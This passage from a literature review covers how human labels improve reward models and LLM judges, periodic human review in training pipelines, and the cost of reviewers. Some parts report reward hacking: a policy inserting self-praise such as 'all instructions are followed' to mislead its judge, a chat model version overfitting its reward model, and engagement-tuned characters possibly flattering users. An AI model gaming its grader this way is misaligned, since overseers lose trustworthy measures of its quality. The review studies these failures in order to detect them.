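These rounds covered about a million pairs, and the remaining tens of millions went through an automated stage. In one version, a pair kept its label if the label matched the best reward model's preference, and otherwise the judges relabelled the pair with gold examples in their prompt. In a stricter version, the researchers trained a separate reward model on the human labels alone. They kept a pair only if its label matched the preference of this model and of either the judges or the best reward model.

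People later checked a random sample of the two reward models' decisions about labels. They agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to flip one. When two older reward models did the filtering, people agreed with 71% and 60%, respectively.

### How much the human labels added

The 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting 26 million pairs averaged 85.8% on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. This comparison can't separate the effect of the human labels from the effects of the language models' work and the amount of data. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the components separately. They ran these tests for only one round because repeating the whole process would have taken too long.

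Human curation raised the starting model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while curation by language models alone raised it by 0.1. Adding similar gold examples to the judges' prompt gained 0.9 points over language-model labelling without them, so human labels can provide some benefit even for pairs that no person has seen.

The benefit also depended on how people worked:

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain over starting model |
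|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus written attributes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people labelled a different subset of the data under each condition. Reward models the researchers had trained on these subsets beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is much harder to explain that way. A team that asks reviewers for a quick preference between two responses may get labels hardly better than the ones it already has.

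The full protocol makes it harder to isolate the human contribution. Annotators could consult models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and for objective questions a language model had often checked the responses before annotation began. People working without such tools agreed with the gold labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. The combination of language models, human curation and retrieved gold examples agreed on 93% and 84%. Part of that difference probably arises because annotators had also used language models to make the gold labels.

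Liu and colleagues also compared eight rounds of human-guided curation with automatic curation of the same pairs. Some versions added discarded pairs back with their labels flipped. The figures are average benchmark scores:

| Round | No curation | Automatic filtering | Human-guided filtering | Human-guided, plus flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
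| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding flipped pairs to automatic filtering barely improved the final score, which was 74.5. Human labels therefore added 4.8 points without flipped pairs and 8.5 with them. Their contribution may be larger, because the automatic version worked on pairs that human labels had helped to find.

Stronger judges might need less human guidance, but the researchers could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time on all the data. Their whole group of judges, used directly on the seven benchmarks, averaged 86.0%. This matched the 8-billion-parameter reward model overall, and the judges did better on the two benchmarks that focus on objective correctness.

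### Whose judgement to buy

Both projects mostly treat human preference as a single standard, although people often want different things from the same model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, a method for dividing a limited number of human labels among people whose preferences a model predicts with varying success.

Each person has a written profile, and a small language model predicts which of two responses that person would prefer. If the model gives one response a probability of p and the true probability is μ, the expected squared error is

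μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Because μ is unknown before a person is asked, the method uses the average prediction of three larger models instead. If the small model predicts 0.8 and the larger ones average 0.3, the expected error is 0.46. If all four predict 0.8, it is 0.16. A human label is more useful where the models disagree, but still has some use where they agree, because the person might make the less likely choice.

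The method then weights these gains by person. Developers can give extra weight to a group that matters more for their application, and a separate setting gives more weight to people whose preferences the training labels represent badly. In one of the two main configurations, members of the chosen group count double, and someone whose labels have a quality score of 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as someone at 0.85. The method repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest weighted gain and updates that person's score until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the best selection according to the estimates, which may be wrong.

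The researchers tested the method on two datasets. OpinionQA contains survey answers from real people, and they used 3,130 respondents from four regions of the United States. Roleplay contains invented people, and a language model generated the preferences that serve as their "human" labels. For both datasets, the researchers revealed existing labels for 20% of the comparisons instead of collecting new ones.

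The quality score is one minus the average squared error, and a revealed label counts as having no error. For respondents in the Midwest, the score was 42.7% with no revealed labels, 54.3% with a random selection and 58.4% with the new method. The common rule of choosing the comparisons about which the small model was least certain gave 53.4%. This rule did worse than random selection in three of the four regions and matched it in the fourth, so the small model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors about real people.

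Giving one group more weight leaves fewer labels for others. On Roleplay, without extra weight for badly represented people, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people gave that group more than a third of the labels. The group's score rose by 9 to 10 points, while the overall average and the scores of the worst-represented people fell. Adding extra weight for badly represented people reduced the group's gain to about 4 points and left the average only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower than with equal treatment.

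### From better labels to a better policy

Higher scores for labels or reward models do not guarantee a better policy. Four studies that used models to extend human labels also trained policies, but only one used reinforcement learning.

For RLTHF, Xu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with Direct Preference Optimization on several versions of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each policy's responses with those of the model before this training, on 4,000 test prompts per dataset:

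| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o's labels plus random corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Labels from the RLTHF reward model | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after the flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat the altered human labels it was meant to reproduce by just over two points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doubtful pairs it left out. This lead is suggestive but not conclusive, because with 4,000 prompts, sampling error alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 0.8 points. On HH-RLHF, using a reward model to overrule a quarter of the original human labels gained 4.7 points with no new human work. Label consistency may therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of careful selection.

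*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) extends a small set of labels to other pairs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. On HH-RLHF, human raters preferred the policy trained on the extended labels in 76.2% of comparisons with a policy trained on 50,000 original labels, a hundred times as many as in the small set. Human ratings are better evidence than a language model's judgements, but the evaluation was small. The result applies to one training method, IPO, a relative of Direct Preference Optimization.

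Both studies trained on fixed pairs of responses, so they could not show whether a policy would learn to exploit the reward model's remaining errors.

Liu and colleagues did run reinforcement learning. They trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with older and newer Skywork reward models, and averaged the policies' scores on four benchmarks of open-ended requests:

| Reward model | Its score on RewardBench | Its average on seven benchmarks | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
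|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 29.1 | 34.3 |
| Older, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, 27 billion | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New, 4 billion | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, 8 billion | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The new reward models produced better policies than the old ones did, and the best of these policies slightly outperformed the official chat versions of the same base models. RewardBench, the best known of the seven benchmarks, predicted policy quality poorly. Two reward models that scored 93.1 and 93.4 on it led to Llama policies 6.6 points apart. The average over all seven benchmarks ranked the reward models in the same order as the policies they trained. But the new and old reward models differ in human involvement, the amount of data and the language models that labelled it, so the test can't show how much the human labels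 contributed.

Ding and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization to train policies on four Roleplay collections, then measured how well each policy predicted people's preferences. They compared these policies with ones trained entirely on the small model's labels or entirely on the dataset's labels. With 20% of the dataset's labels, their method closed 75% to 86% of the gap between the two. Choosing comparisons by the small model's uncertainty, with the same weights for people, closed 40% to 49%, and BAL-PM, an existing selection method, closed 50% to 59%. The gap is small, so the method's average lead over BAL-PM was 0.3 to 0.5 points.

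The weights for different people hardly affected the trained policy. On the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied them, each score for people in the training data changed by at most 0.13 points. The choice of comparisons mattered more, with gains of at least 0.37 points over random or uncertainty-based selection. Deciding whose labels to buy can therefore greatly change how well the training data represents a group while barely changing the policy.

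Thirteen people also ranked responses from four policies on 96 selected cases. The policy trained with the paper's selection method had an average rank of 2.30, about the same as one trained on all the labels (2.31) and better than one trained with random selection (2.75). The policy trained on all the labels came first more often, in 38% of cases compared with 27% for the paper's method. The raters judged whether a response suited a written profile, which is weaker evidence than asking the person the profile describes.

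None of these studies used reinforcement learning to train two policies that differed only in whether people had corrected the reward model's training labels. An earlier method for dividing pairs between human and model annotators was not tested this way either. Ding and colleagues note that its tests covered reward models and choosing the best of several responses. Liu and colleagues' eight-round comparison has already produced reward models trained with and without human guidance. Training a policy on each and asking people to compare the responses would test whether the 8.5-point difference on benchmarks leads to a better policy.

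## Reports of training pipelines that used periodic human review

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained two versions of a summariser, each with 60,000 human labels. People labelled only the starting model's summaries for one version, but kept labelling the policy's latest summaries throughout training for the other. Later pipelines collected far more labels, but few of their reports include such a direct comparison.

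### Labelling throughout training

Each label recorded which of four summaries a person thought best. The policy wrote two million summaries in a run, and a formula set how many labels had to exist before it wrote summary n:

labels needed = initial labels + (total labels − initial labels) × [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²]

A run that starts with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000 would need about 32,000 a quarter of the way through and 47,500 at the halfway point. Training paused whenever the labels fell behind this schedule, and the system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting so that labellers always had work.

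The researchers fitted the reward model before training and refitted it 19 times during training, each time after the same number of new labels. They collected labels faster early on, so about three-quarters of the refits came in the first half. Each refit started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected by then.

Five labellers answered each question in a 5% sample, which gave a measure of agreement. On Reddit posts, two labellers picked the same summary 46% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time. These rough estimates suggest that the labellers shared a standard the researchers hadn't intended.

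Labellers preferred the continuously updated summariser. The paper's introduction says it won 71% of comparisons on Reddit posts, but the detailed results give 64%, and 65% on news articles. Three labellers judged each of 1,024 articles per dataset, so sampling error is only about 1.5 points. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. In the same tests, a Reddit summariser trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Extra labels should not have made the summariser worse, so chance can probably move these results by ten points. The continuously updated summariser scored 14 and 15 points above an even split on the two datasets, which is more than that, so a real benefit is likely, though its size is uncertain.

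The timing made no clear difference on two simpler style tasks with 5,000 labels each. Continuous updating won 50% of comparisons when the aim was a positive tone and 52% when it was vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because these tasks need so little data.

Collecting new labels during training did not correct a flaw in how labellers judged summaries. The continuously updated news summariser copied whole sentences 98% of the time, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 84% of articles. Under their instructions, labellers marked summaries down for inaccuracy but not for copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate.

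The researchers thought the continuous schedule had made this harder to notice. Labellers had to answer quickly, and by the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. A bug in any part of the system also broke the whole run. For future work they recommended working in batches, which meant training the policy against a frozen reward model, sending a sample of its new responses to people, refitting the reward model and repeating.

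### Large batches

Many of the same OpenAI researchers adopted this plan a year later in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They alternated between sending large batches of summary pairs to labellers and retraining on all the labels collected so far. The slower schedule left time to train the labellers, answer their questions in a shared chat room and give them regular feedback. On a subset of pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

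Labellers' standards can drift between batches, and a team could mistake that drift for a change in the policy. As a check for drift, most batches included comparisons between summaries from a supervised baseline and human-written ones. The labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant. Other teams that run periodic reviews could include a similar repeated comparison at little extra cost.

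The project trained reward models at four stages, on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons. To test the third model, the researchers trained policies against it with different KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from their starting point, human approval rose and then fell. Eventually, the reward model tended to prefer the summaries that people liked less.

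In the last stage, people mostly labelled the kind of summary on which the third reward model was least reliable. Of roughly 17,600 new comparisons, about 12,000 involved summaries from policies trained against that model. In more than 8,000 of these, both summaries came from the same policy, which was one of the two that had moved furthest from their starting point.

In the final evaluation, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. This is strong evidence for training on human preferences, but it doesn't show how much the repeated batches contributed, because the later reward models also had better training settings and cleaner data.

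### Weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a shorter cycle of about a week at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with the newest policies and chose between pairs of responses. The researchers added these choices to the existing data, fitted new reward models and trained new policies.

The researchers had crowdworkers label the trained policy's responses because their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had few labelled responses. A policy trained to score highly produces many such responses. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, so the researchers showed crowdworkers several checkpoints at once.

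Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with weekly updates to earlier ones. But the newer policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial stage of data collection, and another on the same number drawn from three sources, with about 15,000 from each: the initial stage, models that used an early reward model to pick the best of several responses, and the weekly policies. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

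This is the best evidence from these early pipelines that labels on later models' responses are more useful than the same number of labels on earlier models' responses. It can't separate the effect of the weekly policies from that of the best-of-several responses. It also covers only helpfulness, with one run of each kind.

The final reward model matched human preferences on 74% of held-out comparisons from the initial stage, 70% of those from the best-of-several models and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better responses, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. The reward model's accuracy can therefore fall from one periodic review to the next while the policy improves.

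"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes a check on training that uses existing human labels and needs no new ones. The researchers split the human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Because both reward models learn from the same crowdworkers' labels, the check can't reveal mistakes that the crowdworkers share.

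The harmlessness data also had a limitation. Crowdworkers chose the *more* harmful response, so the labels showed what to avoid but not how to refuse well. Early policies often recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response instead.

### Llama 2 and the limits of its weekly checks

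Meta collected preference labels weekly for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of openly released models. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two model variants and recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons and trained five successive versions of the model, using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The researchers set aside 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch to test the reward models. The helpfulness model's preferences matched the annotators' on 63% of helpfulness comparisons overall, 81% of those where annotators thought one response was significantly better, and 55% of those where they saw almost no difference. Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many close pairs the sample contains.

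In a separate check, three annotators rated individual responses on a seven-point scale. The reward models' scores were well calibrated against these ratings overall, even though the models were trained only on comparisons. The researchers also checked for reward hacking by scoring responses with another reward model, trained on public data, and saw no divergence between the scores.

*Llama 2* states that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without labels on the latest policy's responses. The steady improvement over five versions is consistent with this, but each version also had more labels than the last, so the effect of newer labels can't be separated from the effect of more labels.

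Human readers also found that the third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. At that stage, the researchers trained each version on the previous version's best-scoring responses, and some abilities had faded. To fix this, they added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. They report considerable improvement but give no figures.

To save money, the Llama 2 team used the latest reward models to choose between candidate policies and asked people to evaluate only major versions. In the final human evaluation, on about 4,000 prompts, the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, which is a win rate of about 53% excluding ties. With GPT-4 as the judge, on a different set of prompts, the latest version won more than 60%, and Meta's own reward models favoured it even more. The different prompts may explain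 part of the gap, but the order of the three results is what one would expect if training had raised the policy's scores from the reward models more than its quality.

### Expert scores on mathematical proofs

People can label everyday chat responses quickly, but checking a long proof requires an expert's time. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a pipeline that began with expert judgements and gradually automated them.

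The DeepSeek researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that required proofs, and a language model wrote candidate proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of these proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

The researchers then trained a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's faults and gives it a score. Provided the output had the right format, its reward was

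1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a flawed proof at 0 receives full credit even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. So experts also rated how well justified the verifier's criticisms were, and the researchers trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. The verifier's new reward was the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. For example, if the experts gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 0, the old reward would be 0.5. If the meta-verifier then rated the criticisms at 0.5, the new reward would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

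With this change, the average rating of the verifier's criticisms on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and part of the training reward, so some of the rise could be reward hacking, which only new expert ratings could rule out.

Next, the verifier became the automatic grader for a policy that writes proofs. The policy also had to assess its own work, and its reward was

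0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its self-assigned score × meta-verifier's rating

A policy that writes a worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder for experts to find. The researchers first helped the experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. Confirming a suspected fault is easier than finding one, and the meta-verifier could do that job too. This led to an automatic procedure:

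1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times, and a majority decides whether it is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof receives a score of 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

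This automatic procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

Repeated analysis works well for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a fault, 32 independent analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of fault, every analysis misses it, and the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as perfect. The policy may well make such mistakes, because the researchers initialised it from the verifier's parameters in each round. Step 5 doesn't catch these proofs, because experts review only those on which the automatic checks were inconclusive. Having experts check a random sample of the proofs labelled 1 would be a better use of their time.

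Experts returned at the end to grade the system's best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions. They accepted complete solutions to 20, including five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each complete solution had also passed all 64 automatic checks. This is good evidence that the final verifier's strongest approvals are reliable. It is weaker evidence that the automatic labels used in training were reliable, and no second policy was trained on expert labels throughout for comparison.

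### Human marks on rubric criteria

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta had people check an LLM judge one criterion at a time. The task was to follow complicated instructions, such as recommending five to eight hikes in order of duration. Annotators decided whether a response met each criterion and explained why. The researchers then trained a judge on these annotations, first to imitate the explanations and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the annotators' decisions.

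They measured agreement on held-out responses with the F1 score, which falls when a judge passes too much or misses too much:

| Judge | F1 against human marks |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained as a judge | 0.515 |
| After imitating human explanations | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

A policy trained with this judge satisfied every criterion on 58.1% of the benchmark's prompts, up from 51.4%. Its score on another benchmark, MultiChallenge, rose from 37.4 to 40.3. The researchers also report that the untrained judge was easier to exploit, but they support this with examples rather than scores from two complete training runs. The human marks clearly improved the judge, but how much they contributed to the policy's improvement is unknown.

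In early experiments, the policy added statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and these sometimes misled the trained judge. After people noticed a pattern in the responses, the researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-praise and one against answers that break off before the end. This change needed no further labels.

### Physicians' criteria as a reward

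OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has become a common source of rubrics for training. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025), which used it only for testing. Its "consensus" criteria cover behaviours that a panel of physicians strongly agreed on, such as referring emergencies and avoiding unsafe advice.

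*RubricsTree* (2026) trains and tests a health assistant on this consensus subset, because agreed criteria should give a less noisy reward. However, the policy then gets no guidance on matters where physicians disagree, which may include many of the harder decisions.

Physicians' agreement on a criterion doesn't show that an LLM judge applies it correctly. *Rubricon* (2026) trained policies on 1,204 HealthBench prompts using two kinds of model-written rubrics, then tested them on 500 other prompts using physicians' criteria. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite graded the responses in both training and testing. The test could show that a training rubric had left something out, but not that a policy had learned to exploit the judge, because the judge would make the same mistakes in both places.

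*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used about 4,000 HealthBench examples for training and 1,000 for testing, with Qwen3-32B as the main grader. It averaged its results over five training runs, which makes them less subject to chance than results from a single run.

HealthBench scores from different projects may not be comparable. Some criteria subtract points for harmful content, and Mahmoud and colleagues converted these into credit for avoiding the harm. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for one useful fact and 5 for another, and subtracts 5 for a dangerous suggestion. A response with only the 10-point fact scores 10/15, or 67%, under the original rule and 15/20, or 75%, after the conversion. Policies avoid most of the penalised content, so the conversion raises scores throughout.

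### Small audits of rubric graders

Several projects from 2026 report human checks of the automatic grader but did not use the results to retrain it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, two of the researchers rescored responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps. Their scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. An average difference of this size is harmless if the grader is sometimes too generous and sometimes too strict, but not if it consistently overscores the responses the policy is learning to write. The researchers also used the same rubric as the grader, so their scores could not reveal criteria missing from it.

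*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a blind comparison of answers from a trained policy and an untrained model to 100 science questions. The human reviewer preferred the trained policy on 72 questions and the untrained model on 6, and had no clear preference on the other 22. With ties excluded, the reviewer and a GPT-4o judge agreed on 69 of the 72 remaining questions (96%).

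That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the reviewer favoured the trained policy in 92% of clear cases. A judge that always picked the trained policy would have agreed with the reviewer on at least 66 of the 72 questions. The audit is good evidence that training improved the answers, but it barely tests whether the judge can recognise cases in which training made them worse. A sample with more of those cases would test this better.

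People can also review the rubrics. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared model-written rubrics with human-revised ones on 200 training examples. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that the model-written ones were too permissive or too vague. Scores under GPT-5.1's rubrics were closest to those under the human-revised ones, with a weighted average difference of 0.115, and the researchers took this as support for using GPT-5.1 to write rubrics at scale. But the average doesn't show whether GPT-5.1's rubrics were mostly more lenient, which would favour risky responses.

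Other pipelines can use human labels but do not require them. In *APTER* (2026), an LLM judge scores each criterion, and human annotations can replace or recalibrate its scores when available.

### Fifteen versions of a chat model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes human labelling across 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025.

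After finalising each version, the team collected new conversations from users and paid testers. Annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were and rewrote poor ones. They also answered two standing questions: whether a response refused a reasonable request, and whether it followed a template that recurred across conversations. The second question covers faults that a reviewer can't see in a single reply, such as the counselling model's habit of beginning most replies with "Okay".

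The team fitted reward models to these preferences and used those models to train the next version. It also tracked superficial features such as length, emoji and stock phrases in the preferred and rejected responses, because a reward model can learn to reward these features instead of quality.

Before launch, annotators compared each version with the previous one. They preferred the newer version in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward models predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. The reward models correctly predicted improvement but overestimated its size.

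After launch, the final test was user behaviour. For a week, Meta gave the new version to about 10% of users and the old one to another 10%, and measured how many people used the characters and how much. Seven of the eight released versions increased engagement. The exception was version 12:

| Measure | Version 12 | Successful versions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's preference for the new version, user conversations | 70.7% | Usually 50% to 65% |
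| Reward model's preference for the new version, internal conversations | 43.7% | – |
| Change in the amount of use | −2.9% | Up to +19.4% |

Version 12 had a high win rate under the reward model on the kind of conversation used to train that model, but not on internal test conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep a new version's win rate under the reward model near 60%, and always below 65%.

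The next three versions stayed within this limit and did better, but the limit is based on a single failure, so the right number could be quite different. The internal figure was a clearer warning because it showed the reward model preferring the *old* version. Acting on it would not have required a week-long test on users.

User behaviour is an independent check on the annotators, but it measures something narrower than quality. People may spend more time with a character that flatters them or keeps them from leaving, and that character would score well on a test based on length of use.

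### What the pipelines compared and disclosed

The pipelines differ most in the evidence that human review improved the policy:

| Pipeline | What people reviewed | When | What their verdicts changed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Sets of four responses | Throughout training | 19 refits of the reward model | Two runs with equal numbers of labels |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs of summaries | In large batches | Successive reward models | Human ratings of the final policies |
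| Bai and colleagues | Pairs of chat responses | About weekly | New reward models and policies | Two runs with equal-sized datasets |
| *Llama 2* | Pairs of chat responses | Weekly | Five versions of the policy | Progress between versions |
| Shao and colleagues | Proofs and criticisms of proofs | In the earlier rounds | The verifier and meta-verifier | Expert grading of the final proofs |
| He and colleagues | Individual rubric criteria | Before policy training | The judge | Agreement with held-out human marks |
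| Nie and colleagues | Chat responses | For each version | Reward models and training data | Week-long tests on users |

Only the 2019 and 2022 comparisons hold the number of labels constant and vary which responses people labelled. Both favour fresh labels, but they used models far weaker than today's and reward models fitted directly to human preferences. Neither tested whether occasional human review improves a modern LLM judge that already grades well.

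Commercial laboratories have little reason to run such comparisons. A second training run costs about as much as the first and produces a policy that the laboratory expects to be worse. When several changes seem useful, a product team usually makes them all at once.

Laboratories also decide what outsiders learn. Meta described its character models almost a year after releasing the last version covered, and its formula for usage refers only to an "aggregate engagement measure", which could mean messages, minutes or something else. Laboratories report successful models more often than abandoned ones. Version 12 was one setback in a successful series, but a project that ended with such a failure might never have been reported.

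## Cost studies: the price and delay of human review

The cost of a human verdict depends on how long the reviewer takes, what an hour of review costs, how many people judge each response and how much of their work is good enough to keep:

cost per usable verdict = hours per verdict × hourly price × reviewers per response / share of work kept

Discarding unreliable labels can by itself more than double the price of human labelling. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" was plural, generic or singular. They earned £15 an hour and labelled 48 comments in about an hour, so 100 labels cost $40.98. Of the 41 crowdworkers who had claimed expertise in English, only 18 passed a filter for attention and accuracy. Counting only the labels from those 18 raises the price to $93.33 per 100.

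The people who passed the filter, including two local students, were still right only 78.5% of the time. A majority vote of roughly a dozen people per comment was right 86.2% of the time, and the best language model, which could search the web, was right 94.5% of the time. A team should therefore test reviewers on responses with known answers before letting them overrule an automatic grader.

### Reviewers' pay and time

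Hourly rates reported in recent studies range from $5 to $500. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test of AI tutors, undergraduates earned $5 an hour, crowdworkers $10 and doctoral students $15. Graders with a degree in the relevant subject earned $35 an hour for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026). *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

Advertised pay varies almost as much. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* (2026) puts average pay for AI trainers at $31 an hour, using listings from several job sites. On 5 December 2026, the median on AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) was $50. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* reports that median rates ranged across platforms from $37 to $180 for medicine and from $20 to $141 for law, partly because platforms hire in different countries.

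Clients pay more for human review than reviewers earn. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, gives an average rate of $86 an hour on its website. Sacra, an investment research firm, says payments to contractors make up 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that ratio, an hour of work that earns a reviewer $86 costs the client about $123 to $143.

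The time per verdict varies even more than the pay. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech cost $416, which implies about 25 seconds per comment at the crowdworkers' hourly rate. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that experienced professionals took an average of 109 minutes to review a model's work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks. The researchers valued this time at $86 using median wages, but noted that such experienced people would probably cost more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed 51 lawyers judging legal documents that a language model had written.

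| Verdict | Source | Time | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a comment is hateful | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | 25 seconds | $12 | $0.08 |
| Whether a one-turn tutoring example is valid | *SafeTutors* | 2.5 minutes | $5 | $0.21 |
| What "they" refers to | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | 75 seconds | $20 | $0.41 |
| Which of two legal documents is better | Yang and colleagues | 1.9 minutes | $125 | $4.00 |
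| How a legal document scores on a rubric | Yang and colleagues | 4.7 minutes | $125 | $9.85 |
| How good a model's work on a professional task is | Patwardhan and colleagues | 109 minutes | $47 | $86 |

The legal times are medians. Yang and colleagues value an hour of work at $125 for the lawyers they recruited through a data company and at $1,000 for lawyers at large firms, who worked for free.

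Comparisons were both cheaper and more accurate than rubric scores in that study. The language model had written each document to one of three intended quality levels. Lawyers chose the document intended to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, while their rubric scores ranked the two correctly only 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the better documents were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer, they estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Quick comparisons could therefore be a poor check on a grader that already favours long answers.

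Teams often pay for several verdicts on each response because experts disagree. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts on 66%. They used three graders for each of three outputs on 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model. Even at an hour each, these would take about 2,000 hours of expert time. *ProfBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks and rubrics, instead required one or more experienced reviewers to approve every stage of an annotator's work, sometimes after several rounds of changes.

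### Human or synthetic labels on a fixed budget

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two tasks, answering helpfully and summarising Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization.

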